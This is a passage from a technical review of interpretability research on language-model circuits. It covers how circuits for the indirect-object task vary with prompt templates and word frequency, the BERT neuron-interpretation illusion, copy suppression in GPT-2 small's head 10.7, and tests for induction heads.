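Here x_d and x_s are the residual stream vectors at the destination and the source. The directions u_k and v_k, with their strengths σ_k, come from a singular value decomposition of the matrix the head uses to compare the two words. Each pair of directions works like a channel, since the score rises when the destination and the source carry matching content along u_k and v_k. The residual stream is a sum of what earlier components wrote, so ACC++ can split each channel's content by component. One component's contribution along one direction is a candidate signal.

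The head then converts its scores into attention weights that add up to 1 over the source words. A signal can therefore increase attention to "Mary" by lowering the score of "John". ACC++ accounts for this by using integrated gradients to estimate each signal's effect on the final attention weight. It removes the strongest signals one by one until the weight falls below a threshold, and the removed signals become connections in the circuit. ACC++ starts tracing from the components that directly raise the logit of the right answer, then moves back to the heads that wrote the signals and repeats the procedure until it reaches components that don't depend on earlier attention.

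Franco and colleagues applied this to 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders, and kept only the prompts that the model answered correctly. They measured the Jaccard overlap between every pair of circuits and repeatedly merged the most similar groups. In GPT-2 small, the prompts formed one ABBA group and one BABA group, with no clear subdivision by wording. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they formed more groups, which were small and followed the wording. In Gemma-2 2B, they tended only weakly to group by name order or wording.

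The result for GPT-2 small fits Rai and colleagues' grouping, which used a different tracing method, and the evidence from sparse autoencoders that ABBA and BABA prompts depend on different features in layer 5. The contrast with Pythia-160M means a researcher can't decide in advance which template differences will matter. Balancing name orders would have been enough for GPT-2 small but would have missed the main source of variation in Pythia-160M.

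The groups were most distinct when the comparison included the direction of each signal as well as the components it connects, and less distinct with components or connections alone. Much of the difference between ABBA and BABA prompts is therefore in the directions of the signals between heads. Head 9.9, one of the name movers in the circuit from 2022, has the same role in both groups, but the signals that reach it at the final "to" have partly opposite directions.

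The researchers traced these signals back in two example sentences. In the BABA sentence "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature labelled "second item in a parallel pair". S-inhibition head 8.6 writes the same feature at "to", and the match leads head 9.9 to attend to "Kelly". In an ABBA sentence the right name comes first, so this feature can't identify it, and the head relies on more general features, such as one for words in parallel structures that repeat or mirror something earlier. The BABA account resembles the position signal that depends on which side of "and" a name first appeared on. The labels are less certain than the signals because a language model wrote and judged the labels. The researchers call the interpretations suggestive.

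The circuits are also incomplete because ACC++ doesn't trace what causes an MLP block to write an important signal, so two circuits that look different could depend on the same earlier computation. The attention weight threshold comes from a rule of thumb applied to each model and dataset, and a different threshold would change how many signals each circuit contains.

### How strong the claim about IOI became

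The first version of the study, from February 2026, states that "there is no single circuit for IOI in any model". A later version describes the same kind of result by saying that IOI circuits are sensitive to prompt structure. Its main comparison covers GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, where the groups are clear. It omits Gemma-2 2B, where the groups were unclear.

The later wording fits the evidence better. Whether two prompts have the same circuit depends on how detailed a description researchers use, and the groups were clearest in the most detailed one. Someone who counts only attention heads could reasonably say that GPT-2 small has one IOI circuit with two kinds of input. The first version itself reports that head 5.9 received nearly the same signals in the ABBA and BABA circuits, and that head 3.2 in one circuit received much the same signal as head 4.7 in the other.

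The later version adds a test with IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. In mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits grouped first by template structure and then by language, so translating a sentence changed the circuit less than reordering its names did. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, but the researchers don't consider this conclusive because there were only six pairs of languages.

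### Choosing the best circuit from several prompts

ACC++ avoids patching, while *Query Circuits* keeps the usual EAP-IG scores and tries to make them work for a single prompt, or "query". The paper finds that scores from one prompt are noisy. On IOI in GPT-2 small, circuits of 1,000 connections found on single prompts recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while a circuit found on the whole dataset recovered about 65 per cent. Averaging over a dataset lowers the scores of connections that score high on one prompt by accident.

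Measuring success on one prompt needs care too, because the usual faithfulness ratio can take extreme values. The researchers replace it with

1 − min(|m(G) − m(C)| / |m(G) − m(G′)|, 1),

where m(G) is the full model's score on the prompt, m(C) is the circuit's and m(G′) is the full model's on the corrupted prompt. The result lies between 0 and 1, and overshooting costs as much as falling short. In one example, the full model scored −0.04 on the prompt and −0.16 on the corrupted version, while the circuit scored 0.10. The usual ratio is 2.15, and the new measure is 0. The limit at 0 keeps a few bad prompts from dominating an average, but it also means that a circuit that misses slightly and one that misses wildly can get the same score.

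A paraphrase of a prompt sometimes gives a circuit that works on the original prompt even when the original prompt's own circuit doesn't. Best-of-N sampling uses this to find better circuits. It takes a prompt and nine paraphrases, finds a circuit on each, runs all ten circuits on the original prompt, and keeps the most faithful one.

They tested this on multiple-choice exam questions with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The corrupted version kept the answer options but replaced the question with "Which is the most possible answer?", so the circuits should capture how the model relates the question to the options. The best of ten circuits scored about 0.6 on average with 5,000 connections, or 1.3 per cent of the model's total. Circuits from the original question alone needed about 200,000 connections to score as well. Averaging scores over the question and its paraphrases worked no better than using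 the question alone, perhaps because averaging weakens connections that matter only for the original wording.

The method chooses a circuit by its score on a prompt and reports that same score, so some of the improvement could come from having ten attempts. To test this, the researchers took the best of ten random circuits. Its score stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 connections, so luck alone can't account for the result. Adding random noise to the original scores nine times, or swapping some connections at random, also helped on exam questions, though less than paraphrasing did. Some of the benefit therefore comes from trying variations of any kind.

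Another experiment gives better evidence that the chosen circuits contain something the model uses, because it measures an effect that played no part in choosing them. The researchers took 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small strongly preferred the stereotypical pronoun and identified gender-related features in each prompt's most and least faithful circuits. Removing the features found in the most faithful circuits from the model reduced the bias by 0.81 logits, while removing those found in the least faithful circuits reduced it by 0.23.

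### What single-prompt circuits share

Explaining one prompt's circuit would reveal nothing about other prompts if their circuits were unrelated. *Query Circuits* tested this on one random IOI prompt by comparing seven circuits of 500 connections each: one from the whole dataset, one from the prompt itself and five from its paraphrases. All seven shared 66 connections, where chance would give practically none. Another 23 appeared in every circuit except the original prompt's own, which suggests that noise in the prompt's scores caused its circuit to miss connections that matter for the task.

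The word "paraphrase" is misleading here, because the IOI paraphrases were other prompts from the dataset, with different names and objects. The researchers used them because they regard all IOI prompts as versions of one another with some words swapped. The 66 connections are common to several examples of a templated task. This finding is more useful than stability under rewording would be, but it doesn't extend to sentences outside the templates. Five more prompts showed the same pattern, though the average Jaccard overlap was only about 0.3, so most of each circuit still varied.

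### Task, group or single prompt

The three kinds of circuit support claims of different breadth.

| Unit | What the circuit describes | What it predicts for a new prompt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The average over a dataset | The same circuit for any prompt that poses the task | May join parts the model never uses together, or lose a rare one |
| Group | Prompts with similar scores or signals | The same circuit if the prompt belongs to the group | Needs a rule for deciding which group a prompt belongs to |
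| Single prompt | One run of the model | Nothing without further tests | Noisy, with no second prompt of its own to check it on |

The narrower units also take more computation. Best-of-N sampling took 132 seconds for an exam question, compared with 9.5 seconds for the question's own circuit. Tracing one IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large with exact patching took about five hours. Attribution graphs, which trace single prompts through a substitute for the model, also require training the substitute.

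Researchers can get some idea of how general a connection is by counting how many single-prompt circuits contain it. In the example with two templates, every template A prompt has the circuit a and c, and every template B prompt has b and c. In the 90/10 dataset, c therefore appears in all the circuits, a in 90 per cent and b in 10 per cent. These counts show that c is shared and that b is used for only a minority of prompts, while averaging hides one fact or the other, depending on the mixture. However, the counts depend on the accuracy of the single-prompt scores, and EAP-IG's scores for one prompt are noisy.

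Franco and colleagues instead represent each group by the circuit with the smallest average distance from the others in the group. The method traced this circuit on a real prompt, so the circuit can't combine parts that never occur together, as an average can. But it may include details peculiar to that prompt, so a researcher still has to test it on the group's other prompts.

A group circuit generalises only to prompts that the group's membership rule covers. For GPT-2 small on IOI, the rule is easy to state because the order of the names decides the group. For Pythia-160M, the groups follow the wording of 15 particular templates, so there is no obvious way to assign a sentence that doesn't come from one of them. Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign new prompts to groups and what to do with groups that people can't describe.

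## Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Two sets of prompts can give different circuits either because the model handles them in different ways or because several circuits describe the same computation about equally well. A low overlap score fits either explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for the second explanation. The study varied how common the words in a prompt were, not the sentence template, so its results apply to templates only by analogy.

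### Copying common and rare words

The model's task is to copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Each prompt has five unrelated words, a target word, ten more unrelated words, and then the first five again. The model should then produce the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the second occurrence of those five words with random words, which leaves no pattern to continue.

Bayat Makou and colleagues counted how often each word occurs in the Pile, the training corpus of the Pythia models. They sorted words into four frequency bands, matched the bands for word length, and drew all the words in a prompt from one band. A control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to frequency. They took three independent samples for each of the five conditions and found a circuit for each sample in five models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits. Their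 main method was ACDC, which works back from the output and removes each connection whose ablation changes the model's output by less than a set threshold.

Circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped less than circuits from two samples of the same band. The gap was too consistent to be chance, but it was only 0.013 to 0.032, so most of the difference between any two circuits was unrelated to word frequency.

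To find out what the remaining differences did, the researchers started with the connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. Accuracy rose almost as much on the other bands as on the band the added connections came from, which suggests that these connections didn't do something only that band needed.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy gained on own band | Accuracy gained on other bands |
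|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 points | 28.2 points |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 points | 43.4 points |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 points | 48.5 points |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 points | 73.3 points |

The same number of random connections added only 1 to 3 points, so the band-specific connections help the model copy, but not rare words or common words in particular. They are also unstable, since about nine in ten appeared in only one of the three samples for their band.

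The connections common to all five conditions recovered 71 per cent of circuit accuracy in the smallest model but only 14 per cent in the largest. Connections found in at least three conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the remaining gap to the full circuit in the four models above 70 million parameters.

Circuits still had a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on their own band. The researchers attribute it to their ablation method because it disappeared when they replaced activations with zeros instead of averages. That explanation is uncertain because, with zeros, the three largest models gained almost nothing on any band, which left little to compare. With averages, the advantage in those models was larger, at 5 to 7 points, though not statistically significant.

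Whole circuits also transferred unevenly. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1 per cent on the more common words, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7 per cent on the rarer ones. The full model scored at least 92.9 per cent on every band, so it could handle the rare words. The researchers point out that the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the connections in the other circuits.

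### Swapping activations between bands

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested whether a model's internal states are interchangeable across bands. They ran the model on a prompt from one band, replaced the residual stream at the last position with the one from a prompt in another band, and checked whether the model gave the second prompt's target. The four larger models did so at least 94 per cent of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within a band.

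Those figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was the last layer in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M and a late layer in the two larger models. By then the residual stream may already hold the answer, so a successful swap may be only weak evidence about how the model computed it.

The model does process rare words differently in one respect. Its prediction settled 78 to 90 per cent of the way through the layers for rare words, compared with 61 to 72 per cent for common words. The researchers did not find the cause.

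They repeated the structural and transfer tests on subject–verb agreement, using subjects from three frequency bands. Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from the same band, and the band-specific connections again helped the other bands nearly as much as their own. The circuits for rarer words were no longer consistently larger, and the uneven transfer reversed in four of the five models. This supports the explanation based on size.

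The closest the study came to changing a template was removing the ten words in the middle of the copying prompt, in a test on Pythia-160M. The circuits for the long and short prompts had an overlap of 0.54. On short prompts, the long-prompt circuit scored 88.9 per cent and the short-prompt circuit 82.7. On long prompts, the short-prompt circuit scored 80.4 per cent, 12 points below the long-prompt circuit. The copying rule and the order of its parts stayed the same, so this is a milder change than most rewordings.

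### A control with two known mechanisms

Broad transfer is informative only if the tests can also detect when transfer is absent, so the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model has to copy a token from the prompt, and after the other, it has to ignore the prompt and answer from a table it memorised during training. In six models, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised rule, while ablating the MLP blocks did the reverse. The ablations, which did not rely on circuit discovery, showed that these six models evidently used two mechanisms.

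Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. The connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

The control shows that the tests can detect two mechanisms that use different kinds of component, but the tests might miss a subtler difference, such as two signals passing through the same heads. The circuits don't distinguish between positions in the prompt or between features within a component, and the researchers don't rule out specialisation at those levels. They also acknowledge that the control doesn't show whether the tests would detect competing mechanisms in an ordinary pretrained model. The main results cover one model family and two tasks, with only three samples per condition.

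### Keeping components or keeping connections

A circuit's score also depends on which connections researchers keep when they test it. The strict test keeps only the connections in the circuit. Source-level evaluation is looser and keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. A component can have hundreds of outgoing connections, so this can restore much of what the discovery method removed.

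Source-level evaluation raised accuracy for the connections common to all five conditions by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and by 85 in Pythia-1.4B, the largest model. In Pythia-1.4B, it made a set of connections that could barely do the task look almost complete.

A transfer test at source level keeps all the outputs of every component in a circuit, which makes two circuits with the same components but different connections nearly identical. Success on such a test therefore doesn't show that the selected connections transfer.

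### Why several circuits can fit one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. It contained 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. On average, 536 ways of assigning logic gates to a circuit's neurons fitted the activations. The researchers also tested two algorithms for XOR, and swapping activations gave exactly the results expected under each. Passing such a test therefore doesn't prove that a network uses one algorithm rather than another.

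The network and the task were fixed, so none of this variation came from the data. The number of explanations grew with network size but fell when the network had to learn up to four tasks at once. Language models are much larger and do many more things, so these counts don't apply directly to them.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for different IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty on connections it had already used. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, an overlap of 0.041. With everything outside the circuit set to zero, each ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. The researchers call the overlap close to chance, although two random circuits of those sizes would share only about 46 connections.

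This experiment shows that very different circuits can pass the same test on the same prompts, but not that the full model has two independent routes to the answer. Removing either circuit from the model cut accuracy to about 46 per cent, even though nearly all of the other circuit remained. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or each circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

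Chen and colleagues also ran 20 searches without the penalty. The circuits averaged 987 connections, but only 20 connections appeared in all of them, and they conclude that there is no common core. Requiring a connection to appear in every circuit is very strict, however. The most frequent connection in the 330 Greater-Than circuits described earlier appeared in 91.5 per cent of them, and at that rate it would have about a one in six chance of appearing in all of 20 independent circuits. The 20 IOI circuits used 6,560 different connections in total, whereas random circuits of that size would use about 15,000, so they overlap much more than random circuits would. As in the frequency study, most circuits may share a core even if very few connections appear in all of them.

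A circuit that can do the task alone may also work differently from the full model. Chen and colleagues found one with three connections that chose the right name on 86.7 per cent of prompts. It runs from the input through the first MLP block and head 10.7 to the output. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which lower the score of names they attend to. The connection into it supplies the information it copies, not the information that determines where it attends. With everything else set to zero, the head probably attends about equally to every word, so it lowers the score of "John" twice and "Mary" once. If so, this circuit finds the answer by counting names, without the S-inhibition heads that steer attention in the full model.

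When the researchers removed those three connections from the IOI circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3 per cent. They also searched with the connections banned, and no circuit they found scored above 80 per cent on the full set of IOI prompts. They still found good circuits for ABBA and BABA prompts separately, and they take this as evidence that none of the three connections is essential. But a circuit can succeed on ABBA prompts alone by always choosing the first name, so the separate circuits may have solved an easier task.

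The number of circuits that pass also depends on how strict the search criterion is. With another discovery method, circuits from different runs overlapped by as little as 0.06 when they only had to choose the right name, but by at least 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

### Backups and the order of removal

Backup components make the choice between circuits more ambiguous. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, compare them to a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without Suzy's throw, so comparing the outcomes with and without it suggests that her throw had no effect.

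In GPT-2 small, ordinary patching gave the IOI name movers a score of 0.14 and their backups 0.74. The backups take over when the name movers fail, which hides the name movers' contribution. The researchers then held some later components at their original values so they couldn't compensate, and averaged over many choices of which components to hold. The name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. A discovery method that scores components one at a time could therefore select the backups and leave out the name movers, which the model normally uses.

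If two routes can each perform the task, a method that removes connections in sequence can remove either one, and the other then becomes necessary. Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC tested the heads within each layer of GPT-2 small. The resulting circuits had 353 connections on average, but only 174 connections appeared in every circuit.

Bayat Makou and colleagues think that small differences in word frequency can decide such close choices. When they ranked connections by EAP-IG score, most band-specific connections fell outside the cutoff for a circuit of the same size, while connections common to all conditions ranked well within it. This supports the view that discovery is unstable for borderline connections and that several circuits are adequate. The ranking doesn't show whether the model also has several complete routes. The researchers say that testing this would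 require ablating multiple circuits.

### Whole components and single neurons

How similar two circuits look depends on the size of the parts they are made of. Li and Subramani compared circuits of attention heads and whole MLP blocks with circuits of individual MLP neurons. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the highest-scoring 10 per cent of parts. They defined a task's circuit as the parts selected for at least half of its prompts.

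| Measure, using EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a single-prompt circuit that belongs to the task circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of whole components are therefore consistent between prompts but not specific to a task, while neuron-level circuits are much more specific and far less consistent. IOI is an exception, because ablating its neuron-level circuit left accuracy on IOI unchanged. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features behaved much like the neuron circuits, so using a more interpretable unit did not make circuits both consistent and specific.

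Shared components are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because a whole MLP block may do one thing for addition and something else for IOI. A component-level analysis would still count the block as the same part in both circuits. Low overlap between the neurons in two circuits is equally hard to interpret, since even different prompts for the same task mostly yield circuits with different neurons.

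The scoring method can affect which components are in a circuit more than the task does. Li and Subramani also used relevance patching, which replaces the gradient in EAP-IG with a different way of passing credit back through the layers. The two methods' component circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, compared with 0.56 between EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks.

### Applying the tests to templates

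Transfer, interchange and the signals between components provide evidence that overlap can't, though each test has its own weakness.

| Test | Evidence for one mechanism | Evidence for different mechanisms | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer in both directions | Each circuit works about as well as the one found on the other prompts | Each circuit fails on the other prompts | A large circuit can contain two mechanisms, and a poor circuit can fail for other reasons |
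| Interchange of activations | Swapping an intermediate result changes the answer as expected | Swaps work within each kind of prompt but not between them | A late swap may only move a finished answer |
| Comparison of signals | The same heads exchange similar information | The same heads exchange different information | Different signals may serve the same purpose |

For IOI, the clearest evidence of different mechanisms is that circuits for ordinary names and for "Person X" fail on each other's prompts. The ABBA and BABA circuits are harder to classify. Franco and colleagues found that the same name mover can receive partly opposite signals in the two orders while keeping its role. Bayat Makou and colleagues compare this to their own result, in which the high-level function is the same but the details differ. Someone who defines a mechanism by the cue that identifies the right name could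 conclude from the same evidence that there are two mechanisms. The tests can show where the computations differ, but researchers still have to decide how much detail their claim covers.

In GPT-2 small, the evidence for transfer between the two groups of agreement templates comes from a single pair of sentences, which isn't enough to choose between the explanations. In Pythia-1b, swaps between long and short sentences had uneven results, which suggests that the two constructions share some of the agreement computation but that their signals aren't fully interchangeable. A useful next test would be to swap the subject's number between GPT-2 small's two groups at several layers, before the model has formed its answer.

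In the entity binding task, Rai and colleagues found that circuits for neighbouring boxes in Qwen2.5-7B overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76, while circuits for the first and last boxes overlapped by 0.41. Transfer also weakened with distance between boxes. This looks more like a gradual shift in how the model handles position than a switch between two unrelated mechanisms.

The frequency study doesn't settle these cases. Replacing a common word with a rare one leaves the grammar and word positions unchanged, whereas a new template can change which cue identifies the answer, where that cue appears, and how far it is from the point where the model predicts the answer. A different computation is therefore more plausible when the template changes.

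### Why overlap figures are not comparable

Published overlap figures range from near zero to above 0.7, but the studies measured different things.

| Study | What changed | How researchers formed the circuits | Overlap | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rai and colleagues | Variant of a task | 600 prompts, top 5% of connections | Medians of 0.45 to 0.55, grouped by transfer result | 0.58 for halves of one variant |
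| *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* | Agreement template | One prompt per circuit | Near zero between the two main groups | Substantial within each group |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Word frequency | 1,050 prompts, size set by a threshold | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.39 to 0.79 for the same band |
| Chen and colleagues | Nothing in the prompts | A search that penalised overlap | 0.04 | About 0.02 by chance |
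| Li and Subramani | Task | Components recurring across 1,000 prompts | 0.56 | 0.23 for two methods on one task |

The figures from Rai and colleagues and from *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* seem to conflict most directly, since both concern different forms of a single task. But averaging over 600 prompts removes much of the noise that remains in single-prompt circuits. The two studies also scored connections differently, and only Rai and colleagues kept circuit size fixed. The near-zero result is for GPT-2 small, whereas most of the pairs in Rai and colleagues' medians come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The agreement templates also differ in grammar, while many of the variants change only the number or position of boxes. Any of these differences could change the overlap score, and no study has varied them one at a time.

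One pair of circuits can overlap less than another yet show a smaller effect of changing the prompts, because baselines differ. Rai and colleagues' pairs that failed to transfer in either direction had a median overlap of 0.45, which is 0.13 below the baseline for two halves of one variant. Pythia-1.4B's circuits for different frequency bands had a lower overlap, 0.366, but this was only 0.019 below their own baseline.

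## Explaining one component across a whole text corpus

Researchers can start with one component and record what it does on naturally occurring text, rather than starting with a behaviour and writing prompts for it. The result still depends on the choice of text, because a component can seem to have different roles in different corpora.

### One neuron with several meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) give the best-known warning against concluding that a neuron detects whatever its top-activating sentences have in common. They represented each sentence as a vector of 768 numbers from the last layer of BERT, a 2018 language model. They treated each number as a neuron and looked at the ten sentences in a dataset that activated it most.

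The Quora sentences that activated neuron 221 most were questions about what particular songs mean. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and opened with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". In a collection of novels, they described people taking objects out of bags and pockets. Each dataset alone would have given a clear but different answer about what the neuron responds to.

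To check that these patterns were real, the researchers had annotators judge sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, but in only 14 per cent of the random sets of sentences. The patterns were therefore mostly real, but they changed with the data. The average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Random directions, which combine all 768 numbers with arbitrary weights, gave patterns just as often as single neurons (82 per cent). A clear pattern is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a neuron to represent one concept.

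Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. First, each dataset covers a narrow range of English, and a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's dataset from its vector. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Third, some annotators were much more likely than others to see a pattern.

Some neurons did have a consistent relationship to particular words. The researchers tested whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single dataset, this held for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs, against 1.7 per cent expected by chance. It held in all four datasets for only 1.9 per cent of pairs, though chance would produce almost none. The researchers call a direction that keeps its meaning everywhere a global concept, and one that keeps it in only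 one dataset a dataset-level concept. They recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. A single sentence template is a far narrower sample of text than any of their datasets.

Researchers who interpret newer models have adopted some of this advice. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) checks that the strongest examples for each neuron come from at least two parts of the Pile, but concedes that the illusion could still occur. The problem also affects sparse autoencoder features, which researchers usually label by giving a language model the examples that activate them most. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) finds that, except for the most interpretable features, accuracy drops sharply from a feature's strongest examples to its weakest. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) adds that even an accurate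 label may fit many other features and so fail to identify the one it describes.

### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, tried to explain what one attention head does on all the text that GPT-2 small might meet. They chose head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. They claim that its main role is copy suppression, which has three steps. In the sentence "All's fair in love and war", these happen at the word "and":

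1. Earlier layers predict that the next word is "love", which is already in the sentence.
2. Head 10.7 attends back to "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

To test this on ordinary text, McDougall and colleagues ran the model on OpenWebText and replaced the head's output with its average. They looked for the completions where this most increased the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. The top 5 per cent accounted for half of the head's total benefit, and 80 per cent of those sampled from this group were cases of copy suppression.

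To qualify, a case needed a token from the context that was among the model's ten strongest predictions just before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. In one example, the text "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe" continues with "passwords", and the head lowers the logit of a third "Adobe".

This sample has a similar weakness to the lists of top sentences for BERT, since it contains only completions where the head was most useful. The head's weights provide evidence that doesn't depend on a sample of text. One set of weights determines what the head writes when it attends to a token. McDougall and colleagues used these weights to calculate how attending to each token in the vocabulary changes every logit. For 84.70 per cent of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. Many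 of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

Another set of weights determines where the head attends. The researchers supposed that the model was predicting a particular token and calculated which token in the context would attract the most attention. For 95.72 per cent of the vocabulary, it was the predicted token itself. They also considered a simpler explanation, that the head attends to earlier copies of the current word. The two explanations are easy to confuse because GPT-2 small uses the same vectors to read words and to predict them. When the researchers repeated the calculation with the current word in place of the predicted one, the match was weaker.

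The head's weights predicted its behaviour on real text fairly well. In 78.24 per cent of cases where the head gave an earlier token more than 10 per cent of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most. The head often suppressed a related form even more strongly, such as "prison" after attending to "prisons". McDougall and colleagues therefore suggest that the head suppresses a word together with its variants.

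### How much of the head this explains

The next test measures how much of the head's effect remains if copy suppression is all it can do. McDougall and colleagues call it copy suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA). A head's output is a sum of vectors, one for each token it attends to, and CSPA removes two things from this sum:

- It replaces a token's vector with an average unless the token is among the 5 per cent of tokens in the context that the model predicts most strongly at that point.
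- From each vector that is left, it keeps only the part that lowers the logit of the token the vector came from.

The researchers then compared the model's predictions with and without this ablation, using the KL divergence. The score is

effect explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA,

where D_CSPA is the average divergence under CSPA and D_MA is the average divergence when the head's whole output is replaced with its mean. Both cover only the head's direct effect on the output, which accounts for most of its effect on the loss. If removing the head changed the predictions by 0.100 and CSPA changed them by 0.023, the score would be 0.77. On OpenWebText it was 76.9 per cent. For the 1 per cent of completions where the head had the greatest effect, it was 88.1 per cent.

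The share of the head's effect that CSPA recovers depends on the measure. McDougall and colleagues found that it recovered 82 per cent when they used the average change in loss, but 45 per cent when they used the average size of the change, regardless of direction. They attribute part of this gap to cases where the head changes the score of a very unlikely token, which affects the loss but hardly affects the KL divergence.

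Head 10.7's score of 76.9 per cent was the highest of any head in the last three layers, but many of the others, which aren't known to be copy suppressors, scored above 50 per cent. Its score is therefore less remarkable than it would be if an ordinary head scored near zero.

CSPA also leaves the head's attention as it was in the full model. It removes the contribution of weakly predicted tokens, but it doesn't test whether the model's predictions can explain how much attention each remaining token gets. In a stricter test, the researchers recalculated the attention from the predictions alone and recovered only 25 per cent of the effect. The score rose to 61 per cent when they allowed for related words and fitted two numbers for every token in the vocabulary. They therefore have a good account of what the head writes, but a less complete one of why it attends to particular tokens.

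### Why the head looked harmful on IOI prompts

The original IOI study didn't explain why a model would have a head that works against the right answer, but copy suppression offers an explanation. The name movers predict "Mary", a word already in the prompt, so the head attends to "Mary" and suppresses it. The copied name is the correct answer in every IOI template, so the head always works against the correct answer there. In web text, the word the model is about to copy is often wrong, so suppressing it reduces the loss on average.

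Head 10.7 improved predictions on average, but it made them worse on almost as many OpenWebText completions as it made them better. Most heads in the last three layers showed a similar near-even split.

The corpus study also changes the interpretation of one of the IOI ablations. Wang and colleagues attributed the small effect of removing the three name movers to backup heads. McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative heads account for 39 per cent of the compensation for their removal. Once the name movers stop predicting "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress, so they stop lowering that name's score.

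Other tasks fit the same account. On repeated sequences of random tokens, head 10.7 lowers the score of the token that would continue the repetition. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) uses prompts that set a fact against a counterfactual alternative. Several heads in GPT-2 promote the counterfactual word, while the two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, strongly favour the fact. On this task, head 10.7 looks like a defence against false information in the prompt. A researcher who studied only one of these tasks would probably have given the head a narrower name.

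It is less clear how widely copy suppression occurs or why it develops. McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker examples in Pythia. They speculate that such heads may form to correct earlier heads that copy too readily. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) provides some support for this order. Early in training, Pythia-160M chose the right name on only 31.7 per cent of IOI prompts, partly because some heads were copying the repeated name. A head that suppresses the repeated name became active later, as accuracy recovered. But the evidence for that head comes from IOI prompts, and it suppresses the wrong name instead of the right one, so this doesn't show that it plays the same role as head 10.7 in ordinary text.

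*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a case that fits less well. In these small models, the suppressing head works in parallel with the copying head and never receives its output, so it can't be responding to the copying head's mistakes.

### Induction heads on random tokens and in ordinary text

Researchers define induction heads by an artificial test and then look for them in ordinary text. If the sequence A B occurred earlier and A occurs again, an induction head raises the logit of B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identify these heads using a sequence of random tokens that is then repeated. During the repeat, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token the first time (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). Because the tokens are random, the model cannot have learned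 the continuation in training.

The test is still in use. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) repeats 50 random tokens and counts a head as an induction head if it is in the top 5 per cent on both scores. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 7 of the 1,024 heads pass. If the two scores were unrelated, two or three would pass on average. The number also depends on the cutoff, so it doesn't measure how many heads use induction on ordinary text.

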